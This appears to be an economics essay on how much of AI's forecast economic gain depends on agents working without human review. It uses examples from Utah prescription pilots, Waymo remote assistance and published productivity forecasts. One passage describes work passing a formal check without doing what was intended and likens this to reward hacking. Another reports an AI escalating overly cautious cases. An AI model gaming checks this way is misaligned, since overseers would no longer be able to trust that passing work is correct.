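A firm that checks one result in five can let fewer errors through by holding each batch of five until someone has read one result, and having the other four read if that one is wrong. This works well when an error affects the whole batch, such as a wrong exchange rate, but hardly helps when errors are scattered. Finished work also has to wait for a person again.

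The sample can favor riskier tasks. The software engineer Osmani argues in *Agentic Code Review* (2026) that the right amount of review depends almost entirely on how much damage a faulty change could do. Suppose the riskiest tenth of tasks accounts for 70% of the expected losses. Someone who reads all of those tasks and a random ninth of the rest still reads one task in five, but prevents 59% of the losses, compared with 16% for an entirely random sample of the same size. The random part is still necessary, because without it the firm would never learn that it had misjudged which tasks are risky.

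### How much a clean sample proves

If an agent's true failure rate is *q*, the chance of finding no failures in *n* random checks is (1 − *q*)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this to 5% and solving for *q* gives the "rule of three":

**with 95% confidence, the failure rate is below about 3 ÷ n**

A reviewer who checks 100 results and finds no failures has shown only that the agent fails less than 3% of the time. Showing a failure rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 such checks. At GDPval's figures, those would take 5,450 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work, and cost $258,000. If the reviewer checks one result in five, the agent will have finished 15,000 tasks by then.

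The rule also assumes that the reviewer never misses an error. A reviewer who detects 80% of errors needs about 3,750 clean checks, and one who detects 13.6%, as Anthropic's paid testers did, needs about 22,000. The count should restart whenever the firm switches models, which may happen long before anyone has made 3,000 checks.

Even a sample of this size can miss rare, very expensive errors. Suppose that one task in 10,000 contains an error that costs $2 million, for an average loss of $200 per task. A full review that catches 80% of these errors would cost $86 per task and prevent $160 of that loss, so it is worth doing. Yet 3,000 checks have a 74% chance of finding no such error, and with such an excellent record the firm would seem to have good reason to stop reviewing. Limiting what the agent can do, for example by capping the payments it can make, is a better protection.

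### Loosening supervision in steps

Utah is using both methods, limits on the agent and gradually lighter checks, in medicine. The state can temporarily relax some of its rules for companies, and since 5 October 2026 it has allowed Nolla Health to issue first-time acne prescriptions by AI. An adult in Utah fills out a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles. In 10 to 15 minutes, the app produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). The AI can only choose from pre-approved treatments, and the app offers no oral drugs and doesn't cover severe acne, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

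| Stage | Patients | What a physician does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Approves every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | Up to the 500th | Reviews every case afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | Reviews a sample afterwards |

Accounts differ on the number of physicians and the frequency of sampling. ABC News, quoting the company, describes two physicians who approve each prescription independently in the first stage, and a 10% sample each month in the third. ASCO AI in Oncology describes one physician and a weekly sample. The company says a physician will also review every third-stage case that involves a side effect or that the system escalates. The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight. To move to the next stage, the AI has to agree with physicians 95% of the time and cause no serious adverse events, and the state has to approve in writing.

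Meeting these conditions is weak evidence of safety because they cover so few patients. If physicians would dispute 10% of an AI's prescriptions, the AI still has about a 6% chance of reaching 95% agreement in the first 100 cases. A serious reaction that affects one patient in 200 has a 61% chance of not appearing among the first 100 patients and an 8% chance of not appearing among 500.

The pilot's safety therefore depends much more on how little harm an acne cream can do. Patients also check the results themselves, since they will notice a rash and can message a physician about it, but they may not notice if the AI has mistaken another condition for acne.

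The app's price starts at $4.99 a month. If a physician's time costs $150 an hour, for example, a two-minute review would cost $5, which would use up the month's fee. Reviewing one prescription in ten would lower the average cost to $0.50 per prescription. At $4.99 a month, the service probably makes sense as a business only in the third stage. For 10,000 patients with one prescription each, physicians would review 1,450 prescriptions, or about one in seven.

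Whether a firm drops review too early depends partly on who pays for mistakes. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids Nolla to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs. An older Utah pilot, in which Doctronic renews existing prescriptions for $4, is less strict. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), citing Jaiswal and colleagues in JAMA Internal Medicine, reports that Doctronic's terms cap damages and require individual arbitration. Doctronic therefore has less reason than Nolla to pay for review.

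Supervision of Doctronic's AI prescription refills was also supposed to loosen. Physicians would review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before any prescription went out, and the next 1,000 afterwards. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in July 2026 the company expected to move soon to fully automated refills. But Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that physicians were still checking every renewal after seven months.

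From January to September, Doctronic received 2,317 requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600. In 13 renewals, both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI over safety. If all 13 were among the requests the AI completed, the rate of disagreement is just over 2%, more than twenty times the 0.1% error rate that 3,000 checks with no errors would establish.

Utah doesn't yet know what it would gain by dropping the review. A status report in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, about three months into the pilot, found no robust evidence of benefits because the office had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident, but an outside security test found potential weaknesses that a malicious user could exploit. This is a problem for any sampling scheme, because finding no errors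 in a sample of ordinary patients doesn't show that the system is safe against people trying to trick it.

### Stepping in only when the agent asks

Sampling spends most of the reviewer's time on work that was fine. If the agent instead hands over the cases it is unsure about, a person can concentrate on those. The span is then

**span = H ÷ (a × E)**

where *H* is the time a person would take to do the task, *a* is the share of tasks on which the agent asks for help and *E* is the time it takes to answer. An agent that asks on one GDPval task in ten, with each answer taking as long as a full review, gives a span of 37. This is the same as checking one in ten at random, but it catches far more errors if the agent asks about the right tasks.

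An agent can escalate too many cases to a human or too few. In its first five months, Doctronic's system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Physicians considered 31% of the escalations overly cautious, which is about 9% of all cases. They agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals at the first review, or 97% counting approval by either the first or the second physician. The system arguably should have escalated the remaining 3%, which is about 2% of all cases. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more. That would reduce the number of overly cautious escalations, but it would probably also increase the number of cases the system wrongly fails to escalate.

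Tuning can't help when the agent lacks the information that would show it should escalate. Nonalgorithmic quotes Jaiswal and colleagues: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." For example, some drugs on Doctronic's list, such as levothyroxine for the thyroid, require blood tests for safe use, but public documents don't show that the system can see a patient's results.

Accuracy also doesn't reliably predict whether an agent requests human help when it should, as the two almost equally accurate agents in Chatrath and colleagues' clinical audits showed.

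### Driverless taxis

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Alphabet, uses this method at a much larger scale. Its remote staff answer specific questions from a car's software but don't watch the cars, and the software can accept or reject their advice. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that, as of 17 February 2026, about 70 people were on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 vehicles, which drove over four million miles a week. The company told Congress that its staff have never driven a car remotely in US road operations, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

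This works out to 43 vehicles per person, but the supervisory span is lower because the cars aren't always moving. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, so each hour of their time covers about 340 miles. If a taxi averages 15 miles an hour, an assumption made here for illustration, a driver would need about 23 hours to cover that distance, which makes the span about 23.

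The same assumptions give a rough estimate of labour cost per mile, if drivers and remote staff both cost $30 an hour:

| Arrangement | Labour cost per mile |
|---|---|
| One driver per car | $2.00 |
| One remote operator per three moving cars | $0.67 |
| Waymo's remote staff | $0.09 |

Replacing the driver with remote staff who answer questions saves about 96% of the driver's cost. The full saving per mile is smaller, because a driverless car also needs expensive sensors and people to clean and charge it. The middle row resembles a rule China long applied, which required about one remote safety operator for every three vehicles. Human Progress reports that China has since loosened it. However good the cars become, a rule like that limits the span to 3, which is even lower than the limit for someone who reads every GDPval result.

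Nobody is watching when a car makes a mistake without realising it needs help. Many cars can also ask for help at once. If each answer takes 30 seconds, 70 people can handle 140 requests a minute. If something unusual happened across a city and 1,000 cars each asked once every two minutes, 500 requests would arrive every minute. Most cars would have to wait if staffing were based on the average number of requests. In a filing to California's regulator about an outage in San Francisco, Waymo said it knew of two cars that first responders had disengaged and moved by hand.

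How well remote staff respond matters more when they watch less. In a report based on an inquiry into seven companies, Senator Markey's office argues that a car with nobody inside needs far stricter safeguards for remote assistance than one with a human backup at the wheel.

### Tests and proofs

A program can check every result at almost no cost. Software tests run the code on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the correct answers, and accounting software can confirm that a ledger balances. Unlike tests, which cover only the cases somebody thought of, a machine-checked proof covers every case of the statement it proves. The author writes every step of the argument in a formal language, and a small program confirms that each step follows from the earlier ones.

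Both methods move human work from reading results to writing an automatic check. Suppose writing a good check takes 40 hours, about as long as 22 reviews of 109 minutes each. Spread over 1,000 tasks, that is 2.4 minutes per task, which would let one person supervise 168 agents. For a job that comes up twice a year, reading the results takes much less time than writing a check.

When these checks fail, it is usually because the work passes the check without doing what the person wanted. Suppose a programmer asks for a function that sorts a list but requires only that the output be in order. A function that always returns an empty list passes, with a valid proof, because the programmer forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input. This is the same problem as the reward hacks that METR's staff look for.

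Someone therefore still has to read the requirement, but this can be much quicker than reading the work. A person who trusts the proof checker can read only the statement at the top of a proof and skip the hundreds of pages below it. A lot of office work has no requirement that can be stated this precisely. Patwardhan and colleagues note that GDPval's graders often considered style, format and relevance as well as correctness, and nobody can write a complete test for whether a manual suits its readers.

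### AI reviewers

When no program can score an agent's work, another model can review it. AI review is already common in software. Osmani cites GitHub's figure that more than one in five code reviews on its platform involve an agent.

The best evidence so far on how often such checks catch errors comes from Anthropic's trial with Claude Code. The automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the human testers caught. But recognising a dangerous command is easier than finding a wrong assumption in a long report. On whole pieces of office work, GDPval's automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, five percentage points less than the experts agreed with each other. That was in 2025, and current models may do better. The figure also measures agreement about which of two documents is preferable, not whether a reviewer finds the errors in one.

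A model can also review its own work, with mixed results. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to check its files carefully, it looked at images of them in 97% of runs, up from 15%. The black squares that had appeared in over half of its PDFs disappeared. The share of its PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell only from 86% to 64%, and its win rate rose by five percentage points.

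An AI reviewer saves the most time when it passes most work and sends the rest to a person. In the following illustration, 5% of results contain an error. The AI reviewer flags 80% of the results with errors and 10% of those without, and a person detects 80% of the errors in the results they read.

| Arrangement | Share a person reads | Supervisory span | Results with an error that take effect |
|---|---|---|---|
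| Person reads everything | 100% | 3.7 | 1.0% |
| AI reviewer flags work for a person | 13.5% | 27 | 1.8% |
| Random sample of the same size | 13.5% | 27 | 4.5% |

The filter keeps most of the protection of a full review for about a seventh of the labour. This holds only if the reviewer's 80% applies to the mistakes the author actually makes, which is doubtful when the two are copies of the same model. They learned from the same data, may misread an instruction in the same way and often lack the same information, such as an abnormal blood test that neither can see.

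Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's attempts at the same task mostly all pass or all fail, which suggests that its mistakes tend to repeat. A reviewer that checks an answer by working it out again would therefore often fail on the same tasks as the author. The data don't cover models that review work, though, and the overlap could be smaller there because spotting a mistake is often easier than avoiding it.

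Extra reviewers add less when they miss the same errors. A check that catches 89% of errors misses 11%. A second, equally accurate check with unrelated weaknesses would reduce that to 1.2%, but an identical one would leave it at 11%. Using another company's model, or giving the reviewer the original documents instead of the author's summary, should reduce the overlap. A firm can measure the remaining overlap by planting known errors and counting how many get past both checks.

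Data from software teams give some reason for caution. Osmani cites figures from Faros AI, a software-analytics company, on 22,000 developers. As teams moved from low to high AI use, incidents per pull request more than tripled and merges without any review rose 31%. He and colleagues found no such deterioration at the company they studied, where most changes also got an automated review. Faros sells products in this market, and its figures don't separate the effects of weaker review and worse code.

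### When it stops being supervision

Vaidya (2026) writes in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* that the Utah pilots could eventually operate without human review. Nolla says physicians are involved in every stage. Both are accurate because "supervision" can mean reviewing each result or overseeing the system as a whole.

On the stricter view, delegation is supervised only if a person checks the result or can step in before it takes effect. By this standard, Nolla's pilot becomes unsupervised in its second stage because, although a physician still reads every case, the patient already has the prescription. Any result that only a program or another AI has checked is also unsupervised. A Waymo car is unsupervised except when it asks for help. Koopman argues similarly in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that a car asking for help could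 count for a few tens of seconds as Level 2 on the industry's scale, where a person must supervise the driving, before it returns to Level 4, where the car drives itself.

On the broader view, people supervise a system if they can see how well it performs and stop it before the losses become serious. Managers supervise employees this way without reading everything they write. Sampling, remote assistance and AI review all count as supervision if somebody checks the results often enough and can halt the work. The main objection is that stopping the system doesn't help the person its last error harmed. This matters a great deal if the error caused a crash, but little if it involved an acne cream that the patient can stop using.

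The choice greatly affects the autonomy-dependent share. The table compares the two views using the illustrative figures above, assuming a perfect agent for the GDPval tasks and a sample of one in five.

| Gain measured | Share if a person must check every result | Share if sampling or remote help counts as supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Labour saved on GDPval tasks | 27% | 5% |
| Buyers' gain on GDPval tasks, elasticity of 1 | 77% | 51% |
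| Taxi drivers' labour saved | 100% | 4% |

The taxi figure is 100% on the stricter view because someone would have to watch each car all the time, which takes as many hours as driving it. The industry could therefore lose almost none of the labour saving, or all of it, under a law that required "human supervision" of driverless taxis without defining the term.

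## Splitting a published forecast by kind of work

Checking every result would remove far more of the gain from driverless taxis than from office tasks, so the share of an economy's gain that depends on unsupervised operation varies with how much of the gain comes from each kind of work. A published forecast can supply the total to divide among these kinds of work. But most forecasts already include an assumption, usually unstated, about whether people check the work.

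### Four forecasts and what they measure

*Agents, robots, and us* (Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues, 2025), a McKinsey Global Institute report, estimates that AI and robots could generate $2.9 trillion of economic value a year in the United States by 2030. This is what people earned in 2024 for the 27% of today's work hours that machines take over in the report's middle scenario. It is not a GDP forecast, and it leaves out the cost of buying and running the machines and the value of whatever people do with the freed time. Software agents account for about 77% of the total and robots for the rest. Only $1.4 trillion depends on recent advances in generative AI.

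The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu expects far less. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, uses a result called Hulten's theorem, which in this case says:

**gain in TFP = share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks**

In Fortune (2024), Acemoglu estimated the share of tasks at 4.6% and the saving at about 14%, which raises total factor productivity by 0.66% over ten years. The first draft put the increase at 0.71%, according to Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024).

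Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) applies a similar method with a timetable for adoption. It projects that generative AI will raise TFP and GDP by 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075. Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) notes that this forecast treats 40% of labour income as exposed to automation. The 2035 figure therefore implies an average saving of under 4% across exposed work, including work where nobody has adopted AI yet. Cunningham also lists a much higher 2023 forecast from Goldman Sachs, which expected generative AI to raise global GDP by 7%.

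Anthropic's estimate starts from 100,000 conversations with its models, in which AI reduced the time a task takes by 80% on average, according to Anthropic's *Economic Research*. From this the company first estimated that widespread adoption would add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth. In January 2026 it lowered the estimate to between 1.0 and 1.2 points to account for tasks at which its models fail, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*.

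Anthropic's figure is for labour productivity, while Acemoglu's is for total factor productivity (TFP). If labour earns 60% of income and capital has time to adjust, 1.1 points of labour productivity growth corresponds to about 0.66 points of TFP growth, which makes Anthropic's gain for one year about the same as Acemoglu's for ten.

### Assisted people or whole tasks

Some forecasts count the time people save while they use AI, and others count whole tasks that people stop doing. Yee and colleagues count the full wage for each automated hour. McKinsey's own article *The next competitive edge in business* attributes almost the same sum to "pairing people and AI tools". Yee and colleagues' calculation fits unsupervised operation better, because in it nobody spends any part of an automated hour working with the machine.

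Acemoglu's 14% is what businesses gain when their staff use generative AI tools, so it measures assistance. The formula would work equally well for automation. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, shows that, to a first approximation, the TFP gain depends on how many tasks AI affects and how much cheaper it makes them, regardless of whether AI does the tasks or helps people do them. Acemoglu's forecast is low because few tasks count and the saving on each is small, and both could change if AI worked alone.

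GDP depends on whether AI does a task outright or helps a worker do it. In Korinek and colleagues' middle scenario, by 2030 workers and firms use AI for 12% of the work people do today, and AI does three quarters of that outright. As an illustration, I solved the production part of their model with these values, leaving out unemployment and AI's effect on research. In this calculation, output per worker is 8.9% higher than it would be without AI. If AI only helped workers, with the same saving on each task, output per worker would be 4.6% higher.

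The share that depends on automation is therefore 48% in output per worker and close to zero in TFP. Much of the extra output goes to the owners of the extra capital, since capital grows by 14% in the first case and 4% in the second. The 48% also overstates how much depends on unsupervised operation, because machines would do most of each task under supervised delegation too.

### Who pays for the checking

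Yee and colleagues multiply employment, wages and automated hours, with no separate term for checking the machines' output. Yet they expect people to "guide, supervise, and verify" in the jobs that agents could mostly do, which include accounting, software development and law. People would have to do that checking in the hours the forecast leaves to them. If it took 27% of the time a person would need to do the work, as GDPval's figures suggest, checking the agents' part of the $2.9 trillion would cost about $0.6 trillion a year.

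Acemoglu's forecast, by contrast, already accounts for most of the review time, because it relies on trials that measure how much an assisted worker finishes in a day. That day includes the time spent reading and correcting the AI's suggestions, so subtracting review time again would count it twice.

Review also affects how many tasks Acemoglu counts. *AI Economics* (2026) explains that he treats only about one in four of the tasks AI could do as worth doing with AI. In its example, AI saves a paralegal 5 minutes on a 20-minute draft, but setup and error review may use up that time. If nobody had to review the draft, more such tasks would be worthwhile. If one in two were, with the same 14% saving, the gain over ten years would double to about 1.3%.

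Anthropic's estimate of an 80% time saving comes from conversations, so it leaves out any time people spend checking the answer after the chat ends. The January 2026 revision subtracts failed tasks but not the time people spend finding the failures. Korinek and colleagues use a much smaller initial saving of 26 to 36% per task, based on field trials and results at leading firms. On a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the first estimate leaves 20 minutes of work and the second leaves 64 to 74. Checking and repair could account for some of that difference, though the two estimates also cover different tasks.

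Anthropic's data also show what people add when they stay involved. The Decoder reports that when customers' software called the model directly, success fell to 50% at tasks of about 3.5 hours. Anthropic estimates that in the Claude.ai chat service this would happen only at about 19 hours, which it credits to users correcting the model along the way. Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index* (2026) splits the productivity estimate the same way, with 1.2 points for chat and 1.0 for direct calls, although direct calls involved harder tasks.

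These conversations date from November 2025. If METR's doubling time of 3.6 months applies to the tasks in them, models can now finish tasks about ten times as long. Fewer failures would move the estimate back towards 1.8 points, and users' corrections would add less.

### Whether the firm reorganises

McKinsey's $2.9 trillion forecast depends on companies redesigning whole processes around agents. Yee and colleagues report that nearly 90% of companies have invested in AI but fewer than 40% see measurable gains, and they suspect that many have only added AI to single tasks. A bank might, for example, give its staff a chatbot without rebuilding how it approves loans.

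Yee and colleagues also expect the redesign to shift oversight from checking individual outputs to setting policies and handling exceptions. Under the stricter definition in the previous section, much of the work overseen this way counts as unsupervised. Although they describe a partnership between people and AI, their forecast therefore depends on people no longer reading most results.

The other three forecasts add up savings on existing tasks. Anthropic also considers bottlenecks, the parts of a job that AI can't speed up. *AI Economics* gives 0.7 points a year as the low end after these adjustments.

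| Forecast | Headline | What it counts | Does it deduct review? | Does it assume reorganised work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yee and colleagues | $2.9 trillion a year by 2030 | Wages for hours that machines take over | No | Yes |
| Acemoglu | 0.66% more TFP over ten years | Savings by people who use AI | Yes, within the trials | No |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | 1.5% more TFP and GDP by 2035 | Savings on exposed tasks as adoption spreads | Within the savings, if at all | No |
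| Anthropic | 1.0 to 1.2 points a year of labour productivity growth | Time saved in conversations | Only failed tasks | No |

### Three tests for a kind of work

To divide any of these totals, we need to know how much each kind of work would lose under supervision. Three things matter most: how cheap a result is to check relative to making it, how much value disappears while it waits for a person, and how large an unnoticed failure would be. The earlier break-even rule extends to all three:

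**share = (R + W − q × d × L) ÷ (H − q × L)**

Here *H* is the cost of having a person do the task, *R* is the review cost and *W* is the value lost by waiting for the reviewer. As before, *q* is the chance of a serious error, *d* is the chance that the reviewer catches it and *L* is the failure loss.

The formula leaves out the costs of computing and repair, and it assumes that demand for the work is fixed. With GDPval's costs ($361 to do the task and $86 to review it), a 1% error rate, a reviewer who catches 80% of errors and a failure loss of $5,000, the share is 15%, as before. Adding a $50 cost for waiting overnight raises the share to 31%. Without that cost, doubling the failure loss to $10,000 lowers the share to 2%.

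Slow review thus raises the value that autonomy adds, while a large potential loss from failure lowers it. People would want dangerous work checked anyway, so that isn't necessarily where autonomy adds the most value. It adds the most where errors cause small losses and checking costs nearly as much as doing the work, or where the result loses its value before anyone can read it.

### Customer support

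One of the best measurements of AI assistance comes from a customer support field trial by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which Korinek and colleagues used as one source for their starting values. Staff who received AI suggestions resolved about 15% more issues per hour, so each issue took about 13% less time. An AI agent that correctly closes more than 13% of cases by itself therefore saves more staff time than assistance does.

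The table shows this for cases that all take the same time. Customers who get a wrong answer come back, and a staff member then handles their case.

| Cases closed without staff | Wrong answers among them | Staff time saved | Share that depends on autonomy, compared with assistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | none | 20% | 35% |
| 50% | none | 50% | 74% |
| 50% | one in five | 40% | 67% |
| 80% | none | 80% | 84% |

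The evidence on cases closed without staff is much weaker than the evidence from the trial. Closure rates such as Intercom's can include many cases with wrong answers, and AI agents tend to get the easy cases, which take staff less time than average.

The rate also depends on what it is a percentage of. In the nearest 2026 example, from medicine, Doctronic's AI recommended renewing the prescription in 72% of early cases but had completed only about a quarter of all requests by September, with physicians still checking.

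Compared with supervised delegation, the share of savings that depends on unsupervised operation varies with how long a case takes staff. The earlier example had a $0.99 agent and a $1 check. With staff at $20 an hour, if a case takes them 12 minutes, the agent saves $3.01 without the check and $2.01 with it, so the share is 33%. If a case takes 6 minutes, the savings are $1.01 and $0.01, and the share is 99%.

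The share rises further because a customer in a live chat may leave while waiting for someone to approve the answer. The loss from a failure is usually small, perhaps a mistaken refund, but customers bear some of it. Short, frequent enquiries are therefore among the strongest cases for unsupervised operation, while a disputed insurance claim is a much weaker case.

### Software, research and professional advice

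Software takes little effort to check where automated tests cover the change, but much more where somebody has to read it. A long review queue holds up work, but most errors are quick to reverse. People already delegate a lot of this work to AI. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) rates, on a scale from 1 to 5, how many decisions users leave to the model. Scripts and code snippets made in Claude Code score 0.53 points higher than the same kinds of output made in chat or in Cowork, the company's agent for office work.

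This shows more delegation but doesn't show less review, because the rating doesn't cover what happens to the code after the session. GitHub release data gave shares of 29% and 67% under two assumptions about how much review holds back. I would place most software in the middle of that range and security-critical code lower.

Research often fails the first test. A reviewer can quickly confirm a formal proof but may need months to learn whether a research direction was good. A false result can also mislead later work long before anyone notices the error. Waiting a day for a person matters little if an experiment takes a month, but even small delays add up when an agent could run hundreds of short experiments in a row.

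Faster research may add little to output by 2030. In Korinek and colleagues' most extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, yet the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger than it would have been without AI. This is mainly because extra research takes decades to accumulate, but also because physical tasks hold research back. Korinek and colleagues call their estimate a lower bound because the model omits some ways AI could speed up its own development. Research may therefore get a small weight in a forecast for 2030 and a very large one in a forecast for 2060.

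Errors in legal and medical advice can cause large losses, and an expert can often check a draft much faster than write one. Both facts lower the share of value that depends on unsupervised operation. Radiology is the best-known example. Anthropic's summary of its January 2026 data lists radiologists among the occupations that AI affects much more than a simple count of tasks suggests. Yet Yee and colleagues report that the number of US radiologists grew by about 3% a year from 2017 to 2024. The Mayo Clinic has expanded its radiology staff by more than half since 2016 while deploying hundreds of AI models. Demand kept growing with doctors in charge, but these figures can't show how much more a clinic would gain if AI worked unsupervised.

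Legal requirements also keep people involved in some work. Yee and colleagues estimate that about one in ten US occupations requires at least one legally mandated skill, mostly in healthcare, law and public services. But for simple advice to people who would otherwise get none, mandatory review by a professional could remove the whole benefit. Someone with mild acne and no doctor, for example, may be able to afford a $4.99 app but not a physician's time.

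| Work | Cost of checking relative to doing | Loss from waiting | Failure loss | Likely share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short support enquiries | High | High | Low | High |
| Software | Low with good tests, otherwise moderate | Moderate | Usually low, occasionally very high | Moderate |
| Research | Low for proofs, high for judgment | Low per step, but it adds up | Delayed and hard to see | Moderate, rising over time |
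| Legal or medical advice | Low to moderate | Low unless urgent | High | Low |
| Simple advice for people without a professional | High relative to the price | High | Varies | High |

### A weighted estimate

The shares can now be combined, as an illustration with round numbers. Suppose that 40% of the gain comes from work with a share of 10%, such as professional advice. Another 40% comes from work with a share of 30%, such as ordinary office work and software. The last 20% comes from work with a share of 90%, such as short support enquiries and driverless taxis. The overall share is then

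**0.4 × 10% + 0.4 × 30% + 0.2 × 90% = 34%**

More than half of that (18 points) comes from the smallest group. The next table varies one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Range | Overall share |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the most dependent work (the other two shrink or grow in proportion) | 5% to 50% | 24% to 55% |
| Share for office work and software | 5% to 77% | 24% to 53% |
| Share for professional advice | 0% to 27% | 30% to 41% |
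| Share for the most dependent work | 50% to 100% | 26% to 36% |

The estimate is most sensitive to how much of the gain is assigned to the work that depends most on unsupervised operation. Moving ten percentage points of the gain to that work from professional advice raises the total dependent share from 34% to 42%, while raising that work's own dependent share by ten points adds only two points to the total. Whether driverless taxis lose 80% or 100% of their gain under supervision therefore matters much less than how much of the gain comes from similar work.

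The share for office work is a close second, and its range comes from two earlier results. The share is 5% if checking one result in five counts as supervision, and 77% if a person must read everything and demand has an elasticity of 1. Korinek and colleagues assume an elasticity of 0.5 between tasks, though they note that estimates range from below 1 to above 1. At 0.5, GDPval's figures gave a share of 47%, which would raise the overall result to 41%.

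Two reasons suggest giving a modest weight to the work that depends most on unsupervised operation. First, people apparently stay most involved where the work is most valuable. In Anthropic's June data, conversations about the work of better-paid occupations had about 1.5 times as many turns as those about the lowest-paid. Second, work takes up less of total spending when it becomes cheap. With an elasticity of 0.5, a 90% fall in the price of a task cuts spending on it to about a third. However, neither usage data nor spending covers work that nobody buys yet.

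The weights also have to be shares of the gain *without* supervision. In the illustration, the most dependent work supplies 20% of that gain but only 3% of the gain that remains when people must check everything. Someone who took the weights from a study of assisted workers would give that work too little weight and estimate the dependent share of the total gain at 21% instead of 34%.

How to adjust a headline number depends on whether it already includes human supervision. McKinsey's $2.9 trillion counts whole hours of work removed, so mandatory supervision would lower it, to about $1.9 trillion if the 34% reduction held. Acemoglu's 0.66% is already based on people being in charge. If we treat assistance as the supervised case, unsupervised operation would raise it to about 1.0%.

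## Economic models that compare autonomous and non-autonomous AI

The 34% estimate assumes that changes in one kind of work don't affect the others. In a real economy, prices fall where work becomes cheap, people move to other jobs, and firms reorganise around whatever is still scarce.

Suppose a hospital spends as much on writing reports as on the doctors who act on them. If agents write the reports for free, a task-by-task sum shows a saving of half the combined cost, whether or not the hospital can treat more patients. If its doctors are fully booked, it can't treat any more unless the people who used to write reports can do the doctors' work, in which case it could treat twice as many.

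Two recent models include adjustments of this kind. They reach nearly opposite conclusions about autonomy, mostly because they make opposite assumptions about errors.

### Workers and solvers

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) starts with an economy that has no AI. Everyone has the same amount of time, but people differ in their knowledge *z*, the share of problems they can solve. Each piece of work, such as answering a complaint or drafting a contract, comes with one problem of unknown difficulty. Solving it produces one unit of output, and failing produces nothing.

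A person working alone therefore produces *z*. People can do better in a firm where "workers" take on the problems and a "solver" helps when they get stuck. Each request takes a fraction *h* of the solver's time, whether or not the solver knows the answer, so one solver can support this many workers:

**n = 1 ÷ (h × (1 − z))**

For example, if *h* is one half and the workers can solve 60% of problems, each worker asks for help 40% of the time and one solver can support five of them. If the solver can solve 90% of problems, the firm produces 4.5 units. The same six people working alone would produce 3.9. The most knowledgeable people become solvers, because their knowledge is worth more when they can apply it to many people's problems.

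Ide and Talamàs then add AI agents, which all have the same knowledge. An autonomous agent can be a *co-worker*, which works on problems either alone or with a human solver it can ask for help, or a *co-pilot*, which helps a human worker. A non-autonomous agent can only be a co-pilot, which is a form of assistance. A co-worker is unsupervised except when it asks for help. The model does not include supervised delegation.

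### Who gains from each kind of AI

As an illustration, the table below shows the model's solution using values from one of the paper's examples. Asking for help takes half a unit of time, people's knowledge is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the AI can solve 85% of problems.

| | No AI | Co-pilots only | Autonomous AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay of the least knowledgeable person | 0.36 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
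| Pay of the most knowledgeable person | 1.58 | 1.24 | 2.00 |
| Average pay | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Output per person, with one agent per person | 0.69 | 0.87 | 1.56 |

The least knowledgeable person can't solve any problems alone. With a co-pilot, this person solves 85% of them and keeps all of the output, because there are more co-pilots than people can use and competition drives their price to zero. An autonomous agent could earn 0.85 by working alone, so half of its time costs about 0.43, and the person who hires it for that time keeps the other 0.43.

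The order is reversed for the most knowledgeable person, who earns more with autonomous agents than with co-pilots. An expert who can solve everything raises an agent's success rate from 85% to 100%. Agents need help so rarely that the expert can support 13 of them and earns 2.00. Co-pilots can't take on routine work for the expert, and they compete with the expert to advise other people, so the expert earns less than without AI.

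Ide and Talamàs prove this pattern in general for people near the bottom and top of the range. Weaker autonomous AI can lower pay at the bottom. In the paper's other example, where the AI solves only 42.5% of problems, autonomous agents reduce the lowest pay from 0.36 to 0.27 because the best solvers switch to helping agents and leave less knowledgeable people to help human workers. Co-pilots of the same quality raise the lowest pay to 0.43 but raise total output by only about 0.5%.

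The model may explain why the results of studies of AI at work seem to conflict. Trials of AI assistants, such as the one in customer support, tend to find that the least skilled staff gain most, but Ide and Talamàs warn that this may not hold for autonomous AI. They cite data from Berger and colleagues showing that, after ChatGPT's release, job advertisements fell for entry-level office work but rose for executives. This pattern fits the model's autonomous case, though interest rates also rose in those years and may have affected hiring.

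### How much output autonomy adds

Ide and Talamàs prove that output is higher with autonomous AI, because a co-pilot can only work by helping a person. Once everyone who wants a co-pilot has one, the remaining computing power goes unused, whereas autonomous agents can use it to work alone. Ide and Talamàs don't estimate how much higher output is, and they leave measuring the trade-off between output and inequality to future research.

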